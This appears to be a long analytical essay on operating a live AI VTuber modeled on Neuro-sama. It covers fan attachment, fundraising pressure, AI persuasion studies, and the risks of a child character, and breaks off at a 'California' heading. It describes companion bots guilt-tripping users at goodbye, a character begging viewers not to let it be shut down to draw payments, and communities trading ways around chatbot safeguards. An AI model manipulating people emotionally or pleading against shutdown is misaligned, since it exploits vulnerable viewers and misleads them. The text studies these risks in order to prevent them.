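Attachment has enough real benefits that an operator shouldn't try to reduce it in every viewer. Wei and colleagues review research on human VTubers, which found that fans gain a sense of belonging and some relief from loneliness and stress. Streams can also be a comfortable social outlet for people with social anxiety. Fans who were more attached reported more stress relief, particularly during periods of isolation. These findings are mostly correlations, but Neuro-sama's fans also say they feel comforted.

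An AI character might provide some of this especially well. Several of the people Ye and colleagues interviewed valued the lack of a human performer, partly because no performer's identity could be exposed. Viewers can also care about the character without worrying about wearing out a real person. That may be a relief to someone who finds friendships tiring, though it could also make friendships seem even more tiring by comparison.

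Hours watched are a poor measure of harm. A fan who watches every day, makes clips and talks to friends on Discord may be doing better than one who watches once a week and feels desperate when the stream ends. Much of the benefit may come from the people around the character. Wei and colleagues found that most viewers who discussed the matter saw the developer, the guests and the fan community as the core of the show.

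### Signs an operator can watch for

Ye and colleagues recommend that platforms and developers monitor for unhealthy reliance and decide beforehand how to intervene, but they don't specify what to look for. *CoMPASS* is a useful starting point because it warns of reliance that makes people less independent, encourages avoidance or brooding, or replaces human support they need. The table below is an untested adaptation of these concerns to a live show.

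| Sign | What it may mean | Harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A viewer repeatedly skips sleep, work or friends to watch | The show is displacing the rest of their life | A joke, or a special event | A moderator asks in private how they are |
| A viewer says that only the character understands them | The character has replaced human support | Role-play or a meme | A person replies kindly and suggests where to find help |
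| A viewer thinks the character loves them or sends them hidden messages | They have misunderstood how the system works | Playing along with the show | A person explains the system, and the character stops playing along |
| A viewer becomes distraught or abusive when the character ignores them | Their mood depends on its replies | An ordinary bad day | A moderator makes calm contact and reports any threats |
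| A viewer mentions suicide or self-harm | They may be in immediate danger | None that is safe to assume | A moderator follows the crisis plan at once |

A change in a viewer's behavior is usually more informative than how much they watch or spend. More than half the fans in the survey watch almost daily, so daily viewing alone means little. There is more reason for concern when a viewer who used to chat with other fans now writes only to the character, or when their spending suddenly rises.

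Software can help find such changes, but most of its warnings would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 regular chatters are seriously dependent, and a program flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 80 dependent viewers and 495 others, so only about 14% of its warnings would be correct. That may be accurate enough for deciding whom a moderator should talk to, but it is far too inaccurate for banning people or having the character comment on their mental health in front of the audience.

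The operator also can't learn anything from chat about viewers who never type. In Li's survey of 301 young VTuber fans, emotional health was among the reasons some stayed passive. The operator can list sources of help and someone to contact privately on the channel page, where silent viewers will see them too.

An anonymous questionnaire twice a year would reach more of these viewers than chat does. The questions should cover the time between shows, such as whether people have missed the character, seen less of friends, or tried and failed to cut down. The operator should invite the same volunteers each time, including those who have stopped watching. Otherwise, anyone who leaves because the show was making them unhappy will drop out of the results, and the audience will seem to be getting healthier.

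### Whether reminders that it is an AI reduce attachment

Ye and colleagues conclude that simply disclosing that a character is an AI is not a sufficient safeguard, because fans show strong affection regardless. Their survey makes this plausible, since most of these fans already call Neuro-sama a tech project and become attached anyway. But the researchers didn't test the effect of repeated reminders, which would have required comparing viewers who saw them with similar viewers who did not. Fans might be even more attached if Vedal hid the technology.

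Some reminders that a character isn't human may increase attachment. Wu and Lingel consider Vedal's openness part of what makes the character feel authentic. Hu and Freeman recommend that AI characters openly engage with their non-human nature to connect with an audience. TechRadar's reporter spoke to people who prefer AI because it spares them the friction of dealing with humans. Reminding them that the character isn't human would only repeat what they like about it.

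Who gives the reminder probably also matters. If Neuro-sama says that it is only a program, this may sound like a confession and lead to another conversation about whether it has feelings. Such conversations helped turn casual viewers into regulars. A plain statement from the operator, outside the story, is less likely to become part of the drama.

A reminder should be most useful when it corrects something viewers get wrong. Neuro-sama's regular fans know that it is an AI, although a newcomer who finds a clip may not. Even regulars may overestimate how often it reads their messages or how much it remembers about them. An operator could publish the share of messages the character answers and explain what its software stores about viewers. A fan who knows that about 99 in 100 messages go unanswered has less reason to feel rejected when theirs does.

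## Handling payments, emotional appeals and persuasion

Fans fund a live AI character's show partly because they feel close to the character, and most are glad to. The same attachment makes a few viewers dependent on the character, so an operator needs a way to tell a fair appeal from an exploitative one.

### What counts as manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. This distinction rules out lies, but a show can also pressure viewers unfairly without saying anything false. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied that kind of pressure in companion chatbots. They looked for cases where a user clearly said goodbye and the chatbot replied by playing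 on an emotion, such as guilt, to override the decision to leave.

Combining the two ideas gives a definition that suits a live show. An appeal is manipulative if it works by making viewers believe something false, or by using their feelings to wear down a decision they have already made.

A character that demands subscriptions to pay for its drone army is performing, because nobody believes in the army. Announcing that 200 more subscriptions will add an hour to the stream is ordinary fundraising, provided it is true. If the character says it will vanish forever when the timer runs out, though another show is already scheduled for Tuesday, the appeal is manipulative. Coaxing a viewer who has just said they can't afford to give is also manipulative, even if every word is accurate.

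Viewers differ in what they take as a joke. A character's line about vanishing forever may amuse thousands of people and frighten ten, and those ten may be the ones who pay. The operator should judge the line by what those ten would believe.

### How the show raises money

A Twitch subscription costs $4.99 a month, according to Ye and colleagues, and comes with perks on the channel. Viewers can also buy subscriptions for one another. Each Bit spent on a paid message earns the streamer about one cent.

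When a channel receives an unusual number of payments in a short time, Twitch starts a "hype train". Viewers have to give a certain amount before a timer runs out to reach the next level, and each level costs more than the last. A subathon is a longer event in which payments extend the stream itself. Neuro-sama's channel has started one every year on December 19, the anniversary of the character's relaunch. Three hype trains during these subathons set Twitch records:

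| Date | Level reached | Subscriptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 |
| December 23, 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 |
| January 5, 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 |

At $4.99 each, the subscriptions on January 5 would have come to about $630,000 before Twitch took its share, compared with about $12,000 for the Bits. The actual total could be quite different because Twitch's prices vary by country. Still, nearly all the money came from subscriptions, which don't buy a reply from the character.

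Humans did much of the persuading. In January 2025, the artist who designed Neuro-sama's avatar urged fans on, and the makers of the game *Valorant* added one subscription for every five that a viewer gave away. Vedal was absent for the 2026 record. Camila, one of the human VTubers in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, drove it by promising to "show feet" and to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama. Matched gifts and silly promises are familiar fundraising methods, and neither requires viewers to believe that the character is in need. Four days later, another attempt with Evil Neuro on stream stopped at level 72. By then, fans may have been short of money or tired of chasing records.

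A hype train can still push people to spend more than they planned. The timer leaves little time to think, and stopping just short of a record can feel like wasting everyone's earlier gifts.

### What a paid message buys

Paid messages can change the show, unlike subscriptions, which only support it. Ye and colleagues had a language model examine the 30 seconds of video on either side of each paid message and judge whether the sender was trying to steer the show or reacting to something that had already happened. It classified 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama as attempts to steer the show, and more than half of those to the two human VTubers as reactions, such as wishing the streamer luck in a tournament.

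A human performer can thank a viewer for a paid request and then ignore it, but a language model receives the request as part of its input, so the payment directly affects its output. Ye and colleagues call this "procedural leverage" and argue that platforms have made the audience's ability to shape the show a paid privilege. They add that a paid message might also influence later replies, depending on what data the platform keeps. A $20 payment could then affect the persona even after the stream ends.

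A viewer who pays for a message takes little of the risk it creates. If someone spends 500 Bits (about $5) to make the character insult a guest, the guest is insulted and the channel may be suspended. Paid messages should therefore pass the same checks as free ones, and the channel page should say that paying gets the character's attention but doesn't guarantee that it will do what the message asks.

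Ye and colleagues also recommend that characters keep answering people who don't pay. At six lines a minute, Neuro-sama could answer every paid message with only about a ninth of its lines, which leaves plenty for everyone else.

In the same logs, 1.59% of the people who chatted with Neuro-sama sent at least one paid message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the human VTubers. Neuro-sama's income from paid messages also varied less from show to show. Ye and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every show earns the same and approaches 1 when one show earns everything. It was 0.24 for Neuro-sama and 0.35 and 0.41 for the human VTubers.

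These numbers are easier to interpret for an imaginary channel where half the shows earn one amount and the other half earn *r* times as much. Its coefficient is:

G = (r − 1) / (2 × (r + 1))

A coefficient of 0.24 then means the better shows earn nearly three times as much as the others. The ratio is nearly six for 0.35 and about ten for 0.41. Neuro-sama's income was steadier than the others', but it still varied a lot.

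The comparison covers only eight Neuro-sama streams, eight of Camila's and six of Filian's, so one stream with unusually high payments could have changed the result. Ye and colleagues think the income is steadier because fans want to steer the show every night. The larger number of paid messages could also explain it, because a total of many small payments varies less.

### Asking whether it matters

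The hype train of December 23, 2025 took place during the same stream in which Neuro-sama asked whether it would ever be real. According to The Express Tribune's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama questions her existence during viral Twitch stream* (2025), the character then told Vedal that it sometimes felt it existed only to entertain people. It asked, "Do I matter to you?" and added that "it would make my day to hear you say it." One clip of the exchange passed 700,000 views on X.

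By the definition above, this was performance. The character was talking to Vedal, asked for words rather than money and called itself "just a silly AI". There is no evidence that the exchange increased payments. However, it happened on a night when fans were giving record sums, and a viewer could easily have answered the question with a gift.

Pleas about shutdown are riskier because they are partly true in a subathon, where the stream ends when the payments stop. A character that begs viewers not to let Vedal switch it off still misleads them about itself, because it will return at the next show. Buyers of Evil Neuro's five-song record *Do Not Reboot*, released in November 2026, can see that the title is fiction, but the same words spoken with two minutes left on a subathon timer would be an appeal for money. Viewers would find that appeal especially hard to refuse from a character that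 looks and sounds like a child.

### How needy lines work without intent

A language model can produce a line like this without wanting anything, because it has learned from a great deal of writing in which people beg each other to stay. If an operator also trains it on the exchanges that earned the most money, it may produce more such lines even though nobody asked for them.

Companion apps often give manipulative replies when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness, gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that developers can prevent them.

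The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They chose the bot's answer at random, so the wording caused the differences in how long people then stayed. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who were told "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. Those who got the most effective reply, which hinted that the bot had "one more thing" to say, stayed for 98.

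Curiosity made people stay after the hint, and anger led many of the others to write back. Guilt did not explain the effect. Some people were being polite. In a sample of those who answered the needy reply, 54% did so courteously. After about 15 minutes with one participant, the bot asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?", which is close to the question Neuro-sama asked Vedal. The participant replied, "You have been more than enough".

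Audience complaints won't reliably expose these tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The needy reply raised the average from 46 to 70 out of 100, while the average for the hint about "one more thing" was 43. An operator who waits for complaints would probably remove the clumsiest appeals but keep the most effective one.

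The findings don't transfer directly to a stream, where most viewers leave without saying goodbye. The nearest equivalent is the end of a subathon, when the whole audience is about to leave. How a needy line from the character affects payments at that point is unknown.

### Whether a trusted character could change opinions

A character could also ask its viewers to support a policy or a candidate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well language models persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something neutral. In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters,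 including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI persuaders moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

The fourth experiment was closer to a fundraising stream. Participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the model to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves. An operator who wants to raise money for charity may therefore do very well without having the character act needy.

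Some of this advantage would disappear on a stream. The AI persuaders wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI persuaders to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A character that speaks a short line every ten seconds is under a similar limit, but it would still be a strong persuader if it matched a coached champion.

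Other features of a stream could make a character more persuasive. The participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. The AI's influence on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A character on air several nights a week could perhaps renew the effect before it faded, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations.

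Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer to testing repetition in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to persuade them. The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question about the policy with two possible answers. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

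This suggests that occasional political remarks from a character would have little effect, even over a couple of months. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is less reassuring for a stream, where the audience has already gathered and the character could spend twenty minutes praising a candidate. However, most viewers would only overhear the argument, and some would leave.

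Neither team tested a character that people had trusted for years. The results are compatible with a beloved character having almost no political influence, and also with it having considerable influence when it makes an open appeal.

Knowing that the character is an AI may not protect viewers from persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants talked to a language model but some believed it was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they assumed its position was fixed. Neuro-sama's fans might be harder to persuade than these participants, since they challenge the character constantly and many believe it can grow.

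A character can also influence opinion when nobody has told it to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a voice AI with no side to argue shifted opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, relative to a control group. When the AI had a side, the shift was 0.96 points in one direction and 0.38 in the other.

Models can influence people in experiments, but so far there is little evidence that they do so elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this influence has not carried over to the real world at all. Even so, an operator loses little by keeping the character out of elections. If a show includes a political segment, briefly explaining beforehand how AI persuades people may help protect the audience, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports.

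### Whether fans give too much

Fans can reply that they know what they are paying for. Paying a programmer for a show one enjoys involves no deception. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 42% of respondents had spent money on Neuro-sama. Of these, 81% named affection for the character as a main reason, and 77% named support for her programmer, Vedal, and his work. One wrote of supporting what they love "because she has brought me laughter."

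In March 2026 the Japanese newspaper The Nikkei criticized Neuro-sama as so immersive that viewers gave excessive amounts of money. This criticism could be right even if fans understand where their money goes, because they may still give more than they can afford.

The payment logs are inconclusive. Across the eight streams, payers without a subscription spent an average of $16.04 on paid messages, and subscribers spent $13.89. Averages this low can still hide a few very large spenders. If one payer in 100 had spent $500, this would account for only $5 of the average. The logs also leave out subathons. An operator could answer much of the criticism by publishing the share of the channel's income that comes from the top 1% of payers.

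### Comparing spending safeguards

Three safeguards could limit harmful spending. Nobody seems to have tested them on a live AI character, so this comparison is a matter of judgment.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it misses | Likely cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Very large totals from one account | People for whom a small sum is too much; second accounts | High if a few people give most of the money |
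| Cooldown between payments | Impulsive repeat payments | Planned overspending; one very large payment | Fewer hype-train records |
| Ban on emotional appeals tied to money | Pressure from the character | Pressure from hosts, other viewers and the timer | A few blocked lines |

The ban should come first, because it is easy to set up and the operator can impose it without the platform's help. Whenever a hype train is running or a subathon timer is low, the software can switch to a stricter output filter that blocks lines about loneliness, abandonment or shutdown. The filter has to check several lines together, since "I'm scared" and "twelve subscriptions to go" may come a minute apart. A person should make the fundraising announcements and follow the same rule as the character.

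An operator can't truly cap spending without the platform's cooperation, but it can limit what the money buys. For example, the software could stop prioritizing a viewer's paid messages after the third one in a show. This would remove one reason to keep paying and prevent a single viewer from taking over. It wouldn't affect subscriptions, which brought in nearly all the money during the record hype trains. For subscriptions, a monthly limit that viewers set themselves would be easier to defend than a fixed one, because it wouldn't stop people who can afford to give more.

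Ye and colleagues suggest cooldown periods for viewers who send many paid messages. In the experiment with farewells, even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than two minutes on average, so a ten-minute wait might outlast a sudden impulse to pay, though this is a guess because the researchers measured time spent chatting, not money. A cooldown also works against a hype train, which rewards fast payments. A simpler way to reduce the pressure is to announce a latest possible end date for every subathon. The one that began in December 2024 ran for four weeks. Viewers who know the date in advance have less reason to feel that their money is keeping the character alive.

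The operator can also check whether emotional lines bring in money. The show's logs record the time of every line and every payment, so someone can compare payments in the five minutes after each needy line with payments in the five minutes after ordinary lines at similar points in other shows. That person shouldn't have a share in the income. If payments rise after the needy lines, the operator should block those lines despite the financial reason to keep them.

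## Deciding whether the character may be a child

Appeals for money are harder to refuse when they come from a character that seems to be a child. The character's age also affects which jokes are acceptable and how much damage one bad line can do. An operator should decide the character's age before the first show, because fans soon grow attached to its avatar and voice.

### How old Neuro-sama is supposed to be

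The Annenberg School for Communication says that the channel presents Neuro-sama as "a 14-year-old girl", but it gives no source. According to the fan-written Virtual YouTuber Wiki, the character has claimed at various times to be 1, 2, 4, 17, 18, 20 and 21, as well as the same age as whoever was asking. In 2023 it said it was born in 1984. The wiki's list doesn't include 14, and neither source quotes Vedal giving an age.

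The character's appearance is more consistent. According to the wiki, the character's first original avatar wore a Japanese schoolgirl's sailor-style uniform by default, and the avatar that replaced it in December 2024 kept the style. The voice is a standard Microsoft one with the pitch raised by 25%. Most people who see the uniform and hear the voice will probably take the character for a schoolgirl, whatever age it gives.

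If a character has no set age, the model makes up a new one each time viewers ask, and a viewer who wants to make sexual jokes can point to the clip in which the character claims to be 21.

### How viewers treat it as a daughter

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 69% of fans accepted "an electronic daughter requiring care and interaction" as a description of their relationship with Neuro-sama. People can choose a ready-made phrase without much conviction, but some fans brought up the idea themselves when asked what had made them regular viewers. Of the answers to that question, 15% touched on the "electronic daughter".

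YouTube commenters use the same language. Hu and Freeman classified 11.76% of their sample, about 220 comments, as being about the character's relationship with its creator, which viewers often described as that of a father and daughter. One wrote that some exchanges would read like "a tired dad talking to his daughter with ADHD." According to the wiki, Vedal hesitated to accept the title of father but eventually embraced the role. Fans call the artist who designed the avatar the character's mother and several regular guests its aunts.

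Another 10.79% of the comments described the character's psychological growth. When Vedal improves the software, some viewers see a girl growing up. One said that Neuro-sama was "getting older and starting to want her independence and privacy." Others thought the character was in a rebellious teenage phase.

If a character introduced as 14 in December 2022 aged with the calendar, it would turn 18 in December 2026. Viewers could then argue that sexual jokes had become acceptable, even though the avatar and voice still suggested a schoolgirl. A live character that is meant to be a child should therefore stay the same age, as cartoon children can for decades.

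### How the role can cause harm

The worst risk is that a crowd pushes a child character into sexual talk in public. One fan told Ye and colleagues that it was entertaining when Neuro-sama countered risqué jokes from the chat, so viewers evidently send them. The researchers don't report what the jokes were about or how the character answered. Even a clever put-down rewards the sender, because it means they got a childlike character to respond to a sexual remark in front of thousands of people. The next viewer may try to go further, and can pay to have the message highlighted.

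The daughter role also attracts protective feelings, which can lead viewers to spend money. One fan told Ye and colleagues that the development streams made Neuro-sama seem like more than "an AI to make money", because someone was caring for its growth. A viewer who feels like a parent may see a subscription as part of that care. According to the wiki, the character has a habit of begging for donations and sometimes complains that a gift was too small. This would be an obvious joke from an adult character, but it can also sound like a need when it comes from a "daughter". Ye and colleagues didn't compare spending between fans who chose "daughter" and other fans, so the size of this effect is unknown.

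A childish manner makes errors and cruelty easier to excuse. When Neuro-sama froze while processing donations, a commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample found it "kind of cute." Another blamed its bad behavior on its training on Reddit and Twitch chat: "Look at what's raising her!" A third called it "a victim of circumstance." The character's behavior does come from choices that people made, but this excuse can also make an insult to a guest look like a stage the character will grow out of.

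It is also difficult to make the character both innocent and cautious. If a viewer asks it to keep a secret from Vedal, it might agree, as a naive child would. That is funny when the secret is a surprise party, but alarming when the request imitates the way an adult isolates a real child. Telling the model to miss adult meanings may produce the innocent answer that completes a dirty joke, but telling it to notice them may make the character sound too knowing for a child. A separate program with no persona should therefore screen messages first, so that the worst ones never reach the character.

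Finally, children in the audience may take the character for someone their own age. All twelve fans whom Ye and colleagues interviewed were adults, so the interviews don't show how a 12-year-old sees Neuro-sama. A child could copy its insults or accept its dares. Even the seemingly harmless segment in which it asked viewers for their birthdays is riskier with children in the chat, because a child who answers gives personal information to thousands of strangers.

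### Sexualized child characters on private platforms

The strongest evidence that people seek out sexualized child characters comes from websites where users build chatbots and talk to them in private. On five of these sites, Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, counted more than 10,000 chatbots that presented as minors and that their makers had labeled as sexualized or set up for sexual role-play. Its report, *Character Flaws*, counts chatbots active at the end of January 2025.

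Nearly all of these characters were on Chub AI. Graphika counted 7,140 there in one category and about 4,000 in another, compared with a little over 100 on the other four sites. Stricter rules on those sites may explain the difference, but Chub AI's explicit labels also make such characters easier to find. Graphika's staff did not chat with any of the characters, so the figures reflect what makers advertised, not what the models wrote.

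The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, has also found criminal images. Hardy (2025) writes in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* that the foundation's analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated images between June 1 and August 7, 2025, the first it had linked directly to chatbots. All 17 came from a single site, so they don't show how often this happens.

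The problem continued after these reports. *AI bots as perpetrator software*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes an investigation of Chub AI by the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Users had held almost 17,000 chats with one of the site's child characters. After the reporters asked about that character, the site blocked it in Germany but left it available in other countries. When a platform deletes such a character, users often bring it back as several modified copies.

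None of this evidence comes from live shows. It comes from chatbots designed for sexual role-play, which people used alone. The operator of a live character usually wants to prevent sexual talk, and viewers can report it. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a live child character would fail.

They do suggest that an operator should prepare for users who seek out this material. There are many of them, and Graphika found that they use coded language and altered spellings to get past moderators. Some will probably find any popular child character, and a list of banned words would stop only those who don't disguise what they write.

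### Whether a model keeps its limits while playing a child

A chatbot built for abuse doesn't show how a model would behave if instructed to refuse. Graphika found makers advertising that their characters worked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and communities exchanging ways around those models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of early 2025 could fail under deliberate attack. It is weaker evidence about today's models, or about a character whose operator is trying to protect it.

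Bans on adult content often failed in the study of 16 character platforms, which is another reason for concern. But the study covered characters in general, and playing a child could make a model safer or less safe. A mention of the character's age might make the model more careful, while an instruction to be innocent and trusting might make it go along with a request it would otherwise refuse.

An operator can test this before the first show by giving the model the same 500 prompts twice, once with the child persona and once without it. The prompts can be mild, such as a compliment on the character's looks, a question about boyfriends or a request to talk in private. The model passes if it changes the subject and fails if it flirts, plays along or agrees to keep a secret. Some prompts should stretch over several messages, since an approach may begin innocently. The operator should get legal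 advice before going beyond mild prompts, because producing a sexual reply from a child character might be a crime in some countries.

Suppose the model fails 15 times with the persona and 5 times without it. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 500) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the persona probably makes the model less safe, though perhaps only slightly. Even with no failures in 500 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 167.

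### What laws and platforms prohibit

Making a child character fictional is not a complete legal defense. German criminal law, heise reports, does not distinguish between real and AI-generated child abuse images. Possessing a purely written description is not a crime, but distributing or publishing it is. A livestream is public, so the leniency toward possessing text probably wouldn't protect an operator.

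German law is also due to become stricter. By June 2027, Germany must implement a European Union directive that explicitly criminalizes creating or distributing AI-generated sexualized content. According to heise, it is still unclear whether the new rules will cover a character that exists only in text.

British and American laws can also apply to fictional children. The UK's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it an offense to possess certain pornographic images of children, even imaginary children. The US PROTECT Act of 2003 covers obscene drawings and cartoons of minors, whether or not the child exists. Because both laws concern images, they are more likely to apply to an avatar or fan art than to a spoken line.

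Platforms can be stricter than the law, and some judge a character by more than its stated age. Caveduck, a service for making AI characters, rejects sexual content if the character's appearance, clothing or overall design resembles a minor's, even when the maker has labeled the character an adult. Under such a rule, sexual content featuring a character in a school uniform could be rejected even if the character says it is 21.

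Calling content a performance may not exempt it from a service's rules either. Neuro-sama appeared on VRChat, a social virtual-reality service, during the subathon that began in December 2025. VRChat's *Creator Guidelines* ban sexist, hateful and harassing content and reject "role-play" as an excuse. An operator has to follow the rules of every service the character visits, as well as those of its main streaming site.

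### The case for child characters

Fiction has always included children, and adults often play them. Bart Simpson has been ten since the 1980s, and an adult, Nancy Cartwright, voices him. Few people think this endangers anyone. A general rule against child characters would remove a lot of good comedy because a few people might misuse such characters.

Most of what a childlike streamer does is harmless too. In a running joke on Neuro-sama's show, Vedal gets the character to cooperate by promising it a cookie. He first tried this when he needed help defusing a bomb in a video game. The character also quarrels with its twin and says it wants to rule the world with drones.

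Defenders can also argue that people who sexualize a child character are responsible for doing so, and that they sexualize adult characters and cartoon animals too. Viewers who think of the character as a daughter might protect it. Some viewers became protective of Evil Neuro after its disappointing birthday stream, and fans like these may well shout down a sexual joke before a moderator sees it.

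These arguments are good for scripted fiction but weaker for a live AI character, because Bart Simpson is innocent only in the script. The writers, the director and Cartwright all understand what a line means, and any of them can object to it. The audience can't change the scene. Even when a human VTuber improvises as a child, the performer is an adult who can recognize a predatory question and refuse to answer it.

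No one reviews a live AI character's lines in advance, and strangers supply many of the prompts. If the operator gives the model only a child's innocence, no adult judgment guides its replies. The operator has to supply that judgment, using both software and a person who watches the whole show.

The character can be a child, but the check on incoming messages has to be very good. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that one chat message in 1,000 is sexual. Without a check, a character that answers 1,080 randomly chosen messages in a three-hour show would answer about one sexual message per show, or 162 in a year of 150 shows. A check that catches 99% of them would leave one or two a year. Answering one might be awkward for a rude adult character, but it could end the show if the character is a child.

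The operator can make the check on chat messages extremely strict, because a busy chat supplies far more messages than the character can answer. Guests' speech is harder to screen this strictly, because a guest who gets no answer will notice.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Main advantage | Risk that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear adult | Ordinary adult jokes don't involve a child | Sexual harassment; an "adult" who still looks like a schoolgirl | An established character needs a new look, and the father-and-daughter comedy changes |
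| An ageless non-human | Little in the design suggests a human child | A childish voice or family jokes can bring the child back | The avatar may be less expressive, and some fans may feel less attached |
| A child with fixed limits | Keeps the innocence and the family comedy | One failure is much more serious; operators can't fully control guests or fan material | Strict screening, constant supervision and fewer subjects to talk about |

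An adult character's avatar, voice, clothes and backstory all need to present it as an adult. If an operator announces that a schoolgirl character is 21 but changes nothing else, viewers will still see a schoolgirl, and a platform with a rule like Caveduck's may treat the character as a minor. An adult character can still tease its creator and fight with its sister, as adults do.

An ageless character needs a nonhuman form, such as an animal, a robot or an object. Neuro-sama is software and has no age, but its uniform and the "daughter" jokes still suggest a child. It has already had two nonhuman forms. In May 2024 it appeared as bread after losing a mock court case against Evil Neuro, and earlier that year Vedal connected it to a robot dog. Neither replaced the usual avatar for long, so they don't prove that fans would accept a permanent change, but they suggest that the character's humor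 doesn't depend entirely on a girl's body.

A new operator should choose one of these first two designs. Most of what makes Neuro-sama funny would also work for a sarcastic adult or a conceited robot. Making the character a child adds parental attachment, which may well make fans more loyal, but it also turns an occasional software failure into a possible scandal about child abuse. None of the four audience studies tested whether fans would like an adult version as much, so it is uncertain how much revenue an operator would lose by avoiding a child character.

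The choice is harder when fans already know the character as a child, because a sudden new body and voice could upset people who have watched for years. But Neuro-sama has had three two-dimensional avatars since its debut, and an operator could make the character look older the next time the avatar changes. Until then, the show needs the limits of the third design.

### The limits a child character needs

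An operator who does choose a child should set these limits before the first show and publish them:

- The character has one stated age, which never rises, and the software blocks any other claim.
- The character never flirts, takes part in a romance or comments on anyone's body. This applies in every language the model can produce. Neuro-sama has answered viewers in Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and French as well as English.
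- A separate checker with no persona screens chat, paid messages and guests' speech, including remarks that depend on a double meaning.
- Moderators ban anyone who sends the character sexual messages, and paying for a message doesn't earn the sender a warning first.
- The character doesn't ask viewers for their age, birthday, school or location.
- The character doesn't contact anyone in private. An update in October 2024 let Neuro-sama call other streamers on Discord, which would be a poor feature for a child character unless a moderator listened to every call.
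- The character never asks for money.
- If the character says something sexual, the person watching the output ends the show and takes down the recording.

The last limit will sometimes end a show because of a misunderstanding. That is acceptable, because without the limit a hesitant moderator would have to decide in a few seconds, in front of a laughing crowd, whether a child character's remark was bad enough to stop the show.

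Guests need their own rules because they speak to the character directly and viewers copy them. Many streamers jokingly flirt with one another, and a guest may do this out of habit. Before the show, the operator should explain that nobody may flirt with the character, pretend to date it or ask it about sex, even as a joke. The guest should also agree that the operator can mute them without discussion. Guests who find this too restrictive can appear with the operator on a different show.

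Fan material is the hardest part to control. VShojo, the VTuber agency that closed in 2025, allowed fans to make and publish sexual works about its characters if the works were original, noncommercial and kept away from people who didn't want to see them. An agency can reasonably do that for adult characters whose performers agree. For a child character, the operator should prohibit all sexual fan material, including stories. The ban should also cover versions that make the character older, because otherwise people can get around it by adding a line about the character's age.

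The operator should also have a person check fan art and videos before they appear on the show, since even one unsuitable picture would reach the whole audience and would seem to have the operator's approval. Someone should regularly search the character-building sites for unofficial copies of the character. An operator who owns the artwork can demand the removal of sexual versions, but copies reappear on Chub AI, so one request will probably rarely be enough.

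If a picture might be illegal, fans should report it to the platform or to a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation's. They should not post it in the fan forum to warn others, because sharing it could be a crime even if they mean to help. The material can be harmful even though the character is invented. Hardy points out that some image models were trained on photographs of real abuse, so a picture of a fictional girl may depend on the abuse of real children.

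## Meeting disclosure rules and laws that protect young viewers

Laws that protect young viewers depend mainly on who is watching, so they can apply even if the character is an adult or a robot. Legislators wrote most of them with private companion chatbots in mind, but few of their definitions mention private conversations. One definition, which takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027, is broad enough to cover almost any character that answers its viewers.

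### California

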